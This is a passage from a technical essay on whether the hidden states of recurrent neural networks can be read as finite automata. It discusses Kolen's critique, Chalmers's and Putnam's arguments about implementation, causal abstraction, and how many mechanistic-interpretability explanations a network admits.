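The ReLU switches at x = 1/2, the same point where a generating partition of the tent map divides the interval. An observer who used the ReLU's state as the symbol would not have to search for the threshold.

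For networks in general, Brenner and colleagues prove a weaker result, which assumes that the network's state stays bounded and that no region's linear update has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. Under these assumptions, the state converges to a fixed point if and only if its symbols eventually stay the same, and to a cycle if and only if its symbols eventually repeat with the same period. This is because when the symbols repeat, the network applies the same combined linear map again and again, and a bounded state must then converge.

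The symbols therefore preserve the type of long-run behaviour, but they need not identify the starting state, and they do not make the next symbol predictable. One ReLU was enough to reproduce the overall structure of the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos. In the diagram of that network's two regions, each region has arrows to itself and to the other, so the diagram allows the same transitions as one for a coin toss. The network is still chaotic, and Kolen's nondeterminism remains.

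Brenner and colleagues do show that the regions can be reproducible. For the Rössler system and for the Lorenz system, a model of atmospheric convection that needed three regions, they trained 20 networks and got the same diagram each time. The regions also closely matched minimal piecewise-linear models that other researchers had built by hand. In ordinary ReLU networks, by contrast, the assignment of regions varied strongly between training runs.

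The analyst still chooses P, the number of ReLUs. With ten ReLUs, a network for the Rössler system used 45 regions instead of two, though four of them covered 80 per cent of the data. The larger network also reproduced the shape of the attractor more accurately, so the extra regions had some use. Brenner and colleagues suggest increasing P until performance levels off, but they say it is still an open question how to tell whether a reconstruction from real data is minimal.

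### How few regions are enough?

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) gives a partial answer based on fixed points. A linear update normally has at most one fixed point, so a network that reproduces Q separate fixed points, each inside a region that it visits, needs at least Q regions. Its P ReLUs can label at most 2^P regions, so 2^P must be at least Q. If a network reproduces all the fixed points and visits exactly Q regions, no piecewise-linear network with the same fixed points can use fewer regions.

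They start with a larger network and simplify it, because small networks are often hard to train. They replace one ReLU at a time with a linear unit, which removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. They never merge two regions that each contain a fixed point. The simplified diagram may not correspond to a working network, so they then retrain the smaller network, starting from the larger one's weights. For a chaotic electronic circuit with five fixed points, they aimed for five regions and three ReLUs. They report that this approach found minimal networks much more often than direct training did, including on memory tasks with input.

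Tamura and Tanaka's method is "minimal" in a different sense from a minimal automaton. Automaton minimization merges states that no future input can tell apart, whereas their method preserves the dynamics and ignores the readout. Suppose a network has two stable fixed points but its readout gives the same output in both, whatever inputs follow. Minimization would merge them, but Tamura and Tanaka's method would keep them separate. Conversely, their method can merge two regions that give different outputs if at most one contains a fixed point. Whether that matters depends on whether an analyst wants to know how the system moves or what the network computes.

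*Position* (2026) describes the symbols of almost-linear networks as preserving key topological properties of the underlying system. But Brenner and colleagues' theorems concern the trained network, so whether the symbols preserve those properties depends on how well the network has learned the system. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) more cautiously treats the symbols as describing how the model partitions its state space. This is not a problem for Kolen's question, which was about the network. The more serious limit is that sigmoid and tanh networks, including those whose extraction he criticized, have no linear regions from which to derive a partition.

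### How much of Kolen's argument remains

These methods address the objection that an extracted automaton merely reflects an arbitrary grid. CrySSMEx derives its regions from differences in behaviour, L* adds a state only on evidence from the network's outputs, and the weights of an almost-linear network determine its boundaries. If CrySSMEx or L* stops with a small automaton, and the recording or search was thorough, the number of states is a finding about that network under its given inputs and readout.

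No method can make a sensitive network finite, but deriving the partition from the network can reveal the problem, because the extracted machine keeps growing. The grid procedure never provides this warning. The growth is ambiguous, though, since the network may be chaotic, count without limit, or contain a very large finite automaton. A positive Lyapunov exponent would point to chaos, but a negative one would leave the other two possibilities open.

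Kolen's second argument still applies wherever the analyst decides what to observe. For a recognizer, the task largely determines this. For the quadratic map, however, Jacobsson could have recorded whether each value was above or below 1/2 instead of whether it increased or decreased, and the same algorithm would have found different machines in the same system.

Blair and Pollack made their grid finer to see whether the extracted machine kept growing. An analyst using CrySSMEx can test for the same growth by recording the network on longer strings. For the toy network that rejects 000, the machine would stay at four states, but for the one that matches a's with b's, it would gain a state for every additional unmatched a. An analyst who made only a short recording would have no reason to expect that growth.

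## What follows for reading neural states as symbols?

An analyst who derives the partition from the network, records it on long strings and sees the machine settle at four states has good reason to trust the number four. But "the network is a four-state automaton" can mean several things:

- The network behaves like the automaton, giving the same output for every string.
- The network's hidden states realize the automaton. Each one counts as one of the automaton's states, and the updates move between them as the automaton's rule requires.
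- The automaton explains the behaviour. The network gives its outputs because its hidden states play the roles that the automaton assigns to them.

An analyst needs only strings and outputs to show that an automaton matches a network's behaviour. Showing that the network realizes the automaton requires evidence about hidden states, such as a proof that each region of hidden states maps inside the region for the automaton's next state. Showing that the automaton explains the network's behaviour also requires knowing what would happen if part of a hidden state were different, and whether the automaton predicts cases that weren't used to build it, including the network's mistakes.

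On Forcada's conditions alone, saying that a network realizes an automaton is no stronger than saying that it matches the automaton's behaviour. If a network's behaviour is regular, its information-processing states always satisfy those conditions, however finely they are intermixed, so an analyst can establish realization without examining any hidden states. Philosophers have discussed a more extreme form of this problem, in which even rocks and walls count as implementing computations.

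### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) summarizes the argument and replies to it. Putnam assumes that an open system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it.

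The states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be mapped onto an automaton without input that alternates between states A and B. We divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and call the sets of total states that the rock passes through in each s1 to s7. No total state recurs, so the sets do not overlap. If we define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. The same method works for any other automaton without input.

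An analyst could do the same to a network. If they ran Kolen's chaotic network for seven steps and put the hidden states from the odd steps in one region and those from the even steps in another, they would get a machine that alternates between two states.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. He argued that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer is anything to which someone can assign 0s and 1s. He thought a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations between program states, could probably prevent the conclusion that everything runs every program. But the symbols would still depend on an outside interpreter, which he considered the deeper problem.

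This is close to Kolen's charge that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to an automaton. But Kolen and Pollack's *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* dismisses the trick of finding more states in a rock by zooming in on its atoms, since anyone can do that with any physical system.

### Transitions that never happened

Putnam matches the rock only to a trace, the sequence of states from a single run of an automaton. Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers more than one run. It requires that if the system were in state a, it would move to state b, however it had reached a. The rock made this move once, under that day's conditions, and a small disturbance at 12:03 could have put it in a state with no label. The automaton may also have states that the run never visits, and Putnam's construction doesn't match those to anything in the rock.

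Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system realizes the trace of an automaton executing a program. He was concerned with whether the psychological states of a brain could be states of a computer, and perhaps a trace is enough to raise that problem. But a trace doesn't help someone extracting an automaton, who wants to know what the network would do with untried strings.

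Chalmers then shows how easy his own requirement is to meet. Suppose a system contains a record of all its inputs so far, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Such a system realizes every automaton that has the right input-output behaviour. To see why, label each record with the state that the automaton would be in after those inputs. Every input sequence has its own record, so the labels never conflict, and each new input leads to a record with the correct next label. (The dial supplies starting points for any states that the automaton can't reach from its usual start.)

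His example is a machine that outputs 0 whatever it reads. A second machine checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it realizes the second.

Recurrent networks often keep such a record without anyone adding it. Take the contractive network from before, h' = h/3 + 2x/3, started at h = 1, with a readout that accepts when h is above 0.5. It accepts when the last symbol was a 1 (or when there has been no symbol), and two states are enough for that. But its hidden states also satisfy every condition for this machine:

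| State | Hidden states | On 0 | On 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 0s since the last 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Odd | No 0s | accept |
| Odd number of 0s since then | 2/9 to 1/3, 2/81 to 1/27, and so on | Even | No 0s | reject |
| Even number of 0s since then | 2/27 to 1/9, 2/243 to 1/81, and so on | Odd | No 0s | reject |

A 0 divides h by three, which moves every point in an odd band to an even band and vice versa. A 1 moves every point to the top band. The network therefore realizes a machine that tracks whether the number of 0s is odd or even, although no output depends on it.

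Minimization would merge the odd and even states. That gives the right answer here, but only because minimization compares states by behaviour alone. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks actually kept many redundant states after training, and the two-state machine that reproduces their outputs omits them.

Tolerance to noise distinguishes the two machines better. The regions for "last symbol 1" and "last symbol 0" stay separate under noise of up to about 0.11 per step, but noise of 0.01 would blur the odd and even bands within four 0s.

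Chalmers's own remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of components. Each component has its own physical region, and its next value can depend on the others. A system could still fake this with records, but every component would need a record of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers regards the logical possibility of such a system as a flaw in his account. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can store one variable in different places at different times.

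Extracted automata usually have states without parts, so they get only the weaker protection, though some could get more. For example, the Tomita language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs an automaton with four states, which we can also describe using two yes-or-no components, one for each parity. A network that stored the two parities in separate neurons would realize the version with components, while a network with four unstructured clusters might realize only the version without them.

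### Which extracted automata pass

The one-neuron memory passes Chalmers's test for transitions because every point in each region goes to the correct next region. The four-state automaton for strings without 000 also passes if the cuts in the toy network are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With four equal cells, it passes only for the hidden states that strings produce. For example, h = 0.22 lies in the cell that the automaton treats as permanently rejecting, but the network would accept there, and a 1 would return it to the start. This matters only if "however it got there" includes hidden states that no input can produce.

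The deterministic machines that the grid procedure extracted from the doubling map fail Chalmers's test. For example, the machine that always alternates between the halves is wrong about the point 0.1, which moves to 0.2 and so stays in the same half. The procedure tests only one vector per cell, so it repeats Putnam's mistake of turning something that happened once into a rule. If a network's sensitivity to initial conditions keeps affecting its outputs, no finite automaton will pass the test at any resolution, so on this point the test supports Kolen.

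An analyst can also test an automaton by intervening. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a definition of this kind. Let L be the network, H the proposed computation, and τ a map that translates states of L into states of H. For each permitted intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the computation. The definition requires

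τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the computation and running it.

A common experiment, called an interchange intervention, takes an internal value from the network's run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. Swapping a recurrent network's whole hidden state reveals nothing new, because the network then continues as if it had read the other string, and the analyst could have just run it on that string. The experiment is informative only if it changes part of the hidden state. In the network with two parities, replacing the part that stores the parity of the 0s should change that parity and leave the other unchanged. The analyst can't derive this prediction from an automaton whose states have no parts.

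Passing these tests shows that a description is correct, but other descriptions may be correct too. Chalmers accepts that most systems realize more than one automaton and that an observer may choose among them. He doesn't consider this a problem, because few systems realize any given complex automaton, and whether one does is still an objective question. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation even allow one system to realize different complex automata at once.

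Kolen's second argument survives because the observer can choose how to divide the state space. Dividing the rotating point's circle in two ways gave two correct records from different language classes. An analyst who reports that a network realizes a particular four-state automaton under a stated partition and readout may have found an objective fact. Saying that the network has four states is a stronger claim because it implies that no other division would have been as good.

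### Correct descriptions that cannot be translated

Having several correct descriptions of a system is a problem when we can't work out one from another, which is often the case. Suppose one observer of the doubling map records only whether the point is in the upper quarter of the interval, and another records only whether it is in the lower quarter. Neither can work out the other's record from their own.

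| Start | Points visited, repeating | Ever in the upper quarter? | Ever in the lower quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | no | no |
| 3/7 | 3/7, 6/7, 5/7 | yes | no |
| 4/7 | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | no | yes |

The observer of the upper quarter can never tell 1/3 from 4/7, but the observer of the lower quarter can within two steps. Likewise, the observer of the lower quarter can't tell 1/3 from 3/7. Neither observer's record determines the other's, however long it gets, but someone who used both cuts could identify almost every starting point.

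Peter beim Graben and Harald Atmanspacher call such descriptions incompatible or complementary, by analogy with quantum physics. They argued in 2006 that we should generally expect incompatibility from ad hoc partitions, and that generating partitions avoid it. If an observer's symbols eventually identify the state, every other observer's record follows from them.

They propose choosing a partition that is stable under the system's own dynamics. If a system settles down, the natural regions are its basins of attraction, each of which contains all the starting states that end up in the same place. For a chaotic map, the criterion favours Markov partitions, in which boundary points move only to boundary points. The doubling map's cut at 3/4 fails this test, but adding a cut at 1/2 fixes the problem, since 3/4 moves to 1/2 and 1/2 moves to 0, an endpoint of the interval.

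Requiring the regions to be stable under the update excludes some bad partitions, but a single cut at 1/2, cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, and cuts at 1/2 and 3/4 all pass, and they give different machines. The requirement is harder to meet for a network with input, because the regions have to be stable under the update for every symbol. Casey's theorem guarantees such regions if the network robustly behaves like a finite automaton. For other networks, there may be no small stable partition.

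### How many explanations can one network have?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks, have recently measured how many explanations pass the field's own tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used non-recurrent networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

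Starting from the network, they looked for circuits (parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed) and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

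As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

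These counts need some care. The same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, and a network with spare capacity may well run the same algorithm twice. A circuit that works alone may also contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since rejecting a quite different explanation for having one extra node seems arbitrary.

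XOR is also an unusually permissive task, because it has only four possible inputs and many combinations of gates agree on all of them. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A recognizer that must classify strings of every length correctly is far more constrained, and its behaviour determines a unique minimal automaton. But its outputs don't determine where the states are in the hidden space, or whether the network uses a larger machine with the same behaviour.

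### Maps that can find any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues tested a limited set of mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without limits, and proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. Their theorem needs further assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
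3. Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second assumption, that no two inputs share a hidden state, amounts to Chalmers's record of inputs. It allows a sufficiently complicated map to attach any intermediate result to each input. The third assumption then allows the map to assign a hidden state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires after an intervention.

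The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find one. In one experiment, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which represents the order of the names. The researchers measured how often an interchange intervention on the matching part of the network gave the output that the algorithm predicted.

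With a flexible non-linear map, the score was near 100 per cent for models with random weights. It was also high for trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the score was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, the score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

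The maps had limits. In another task, which asked whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, one proposed algorithm just copied the first vector to an intermediate step. Its score stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough. The map learned for the language models failed when the names in the test sentences were absent from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues take this failure as a sign that the test should include generalization, and Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that these questions are best studied through prediction and generalization.

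Geiger and colleagues also give an example of how much even a simple map can change. A circuit reads four bits and stores two results. D₁ records whether the first two bits are equal. D₂ records whether D₁ matches the result of the same comparison on the last two bits, and the circuit copies D₂ to its output. No single variable records whether the last two bits are equal. But they are equal exactly when D₁ equals D₂, so we can replace D₂ with a new variable for "D₁ equals D₂" without losing information. The circuit now appears to make two separate comparisons and then combine them.

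*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that restricting the maps to linear ones, the usual defence, still lets them link causally unrelated features so that the features imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. But simple rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a given network and algorithm, the map between them is not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

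In automaton extraction, the partition serves as the map from neural states to symbols. Two intervals are enough to read the network that remembers the last symbol as a two-state machine, but reading it as a machine that counts 0s requires infinitely many ever-narrower bands. An analyst who reports an automaton should therefore report how complicated its regions are and test it on strings that did not influence the choice of regions. Running the same extraction on a network with random weights is a useful control, as it was for clusters.

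### Describing a network without dividing it

Kolen's answer was to give up looking for states. He proposed treating recurrent networks as non-linear versions of iterated function systems, in which each input symbol selects a function and the hidden state is the result of applying those functions in turn. The contractive network has two functions, h/3 for the symbol 0 and h/3 + 2/3 for the symbol 1. If x₁ is the latest symbol, x₂ the one before it and so on, then after a long string

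h ≈ 2x₁/3 + 2x₂/9 + 2x₃/27 + …

This one line gives the position of every cluster and shows why older symbols matter less, without needing a partition. Describing the functions is even more useful for the toy network that matches a's with b's, because no finite automaton is correct for it. Two multiplications and a cap at 1 explain that network completely. Each a multiplies h by 0.4 and each b multiplies it by 2.5, and because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, each b exactly undoes an earlier a.

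Kolen goes further and writes that information-processing abstractions make no sense for systems with continuous states. The one-neuron memory is a counterexample, since it has a continuous state and provably contains a two-state automaton. His alternative is also much harder to use on a network with a hundred neurons, where the functions are formulas too long to read.

Fixed-point analysis, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak popularized for trained recurrent networks in 2013, makes such functions easier to study. The analyst holds the input constant, searches for hidden states that the update leaves unchanged or nearly so, and works out how small differences from each one change. For the one-neuron memory during a hold, the update is h' = tanh(2h), with fixed points at about −0.958, 0 and 0.958. At each step, a small difference from either outer point shrinks to about a sixth of its size,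 while a small difference from 0 doubles. The outer points therefore store the two memories, and 0 is the boundary between them.

The analysis also shows how easily a memory can be erased. When a hold adds −0.53 to the neuron's input, the network still has a stable "on" state, at about 0.738. But the unstable fixed point has moved up to about 0.674, so a disturbance of only 0.07 can erase the memory. A two-state diagram would not show this change. The method is less informative if the input changes at every step, because the hidden state may never get close to any single symbol's fixed points.

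Both approaches describe how the hidden state moves but leave open what it represents. In networks that predict sequences, it may represent a belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible states of the source that produces the sequence. Suppose the source has two states. In state A, it always emits a 1 and then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it is equally likely to emit a 1 and stay or to emit a 0 and return to A. After a 0, the observer knows that the source is in A. If n 1s follow, the probability of B becomes n/(n + 1). The probability that the next symbol is a 0 is therefore 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2 as the run continues.

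The source has two states, but the observer needs a different belief for every possible run of 1s. These beliefs are also the source's causal states. A machine that stopped counting 1s at ten would predict the probability of every later symbol to within 0.05, so a finite automaton could describe a good predictor fairly well, though it would still impose steps on a smooth approach to certainty.

Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the output of small sources like this one contain a linear image of the belief states, including the fractal patterns they sometimes form. Members of the same group later found similar geometry in recurrent networks. If that holds generally, dividing a predictor's hidden states into clusters discards the probabilities it uses to predict. But finding beliefs with a fitted linear map raises the same worries as finding an algorithm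 with one. Beliefs depend largely on recent symbols, and so do the hidden states of an untrained contractive network, so the same test has to be run on the network before training.

### If the network is only a means

None of this matters to someone who wants an automaton and has no interest in the network. Kolen explicitly exempts this engineering use, in which engineers discard the network after extracting the automaton. He compares it to linear programming, where the best solution lies at a corner of a many-sided shape. Some algorithms move along the edges from corner to corner, while others cut through the interior. Kolen likens ordinary algorithms for learning automata, which search from one machine to another, to the first kind, and network training to the second. Training passes through hidden-state spaces that an observer could read as several different automata.

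The engineer can therefore judge the automaton by its accuracy and ignore its fidelity to the network, even if the extraction corrected the network's mistakes instead of reproducing them.

Kolen questioned whether going through a network is worthwhile. He was criticizing a 1993 proposal to replace the continuous hidden state with a discrete step function. Its inventors justified the change by saying that they only wanted to learn regular languages, and Kolen pointed out that efficient algorithms for that already existed, citing Angluin's L*. But L* needs answers about particular strings, and an engineer with only a fixed set of examples may have no source for those answers except a trained network, which is sometimes wrong.

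The exception depends on discarding the network. An engineer could safely use the automaton that Wang and colleagues extracted for the strings without 000, even though the network it came from failed on nearly all long strings. It would be a serious mistake to take the automaton as evidence that the network works and use the network instead.
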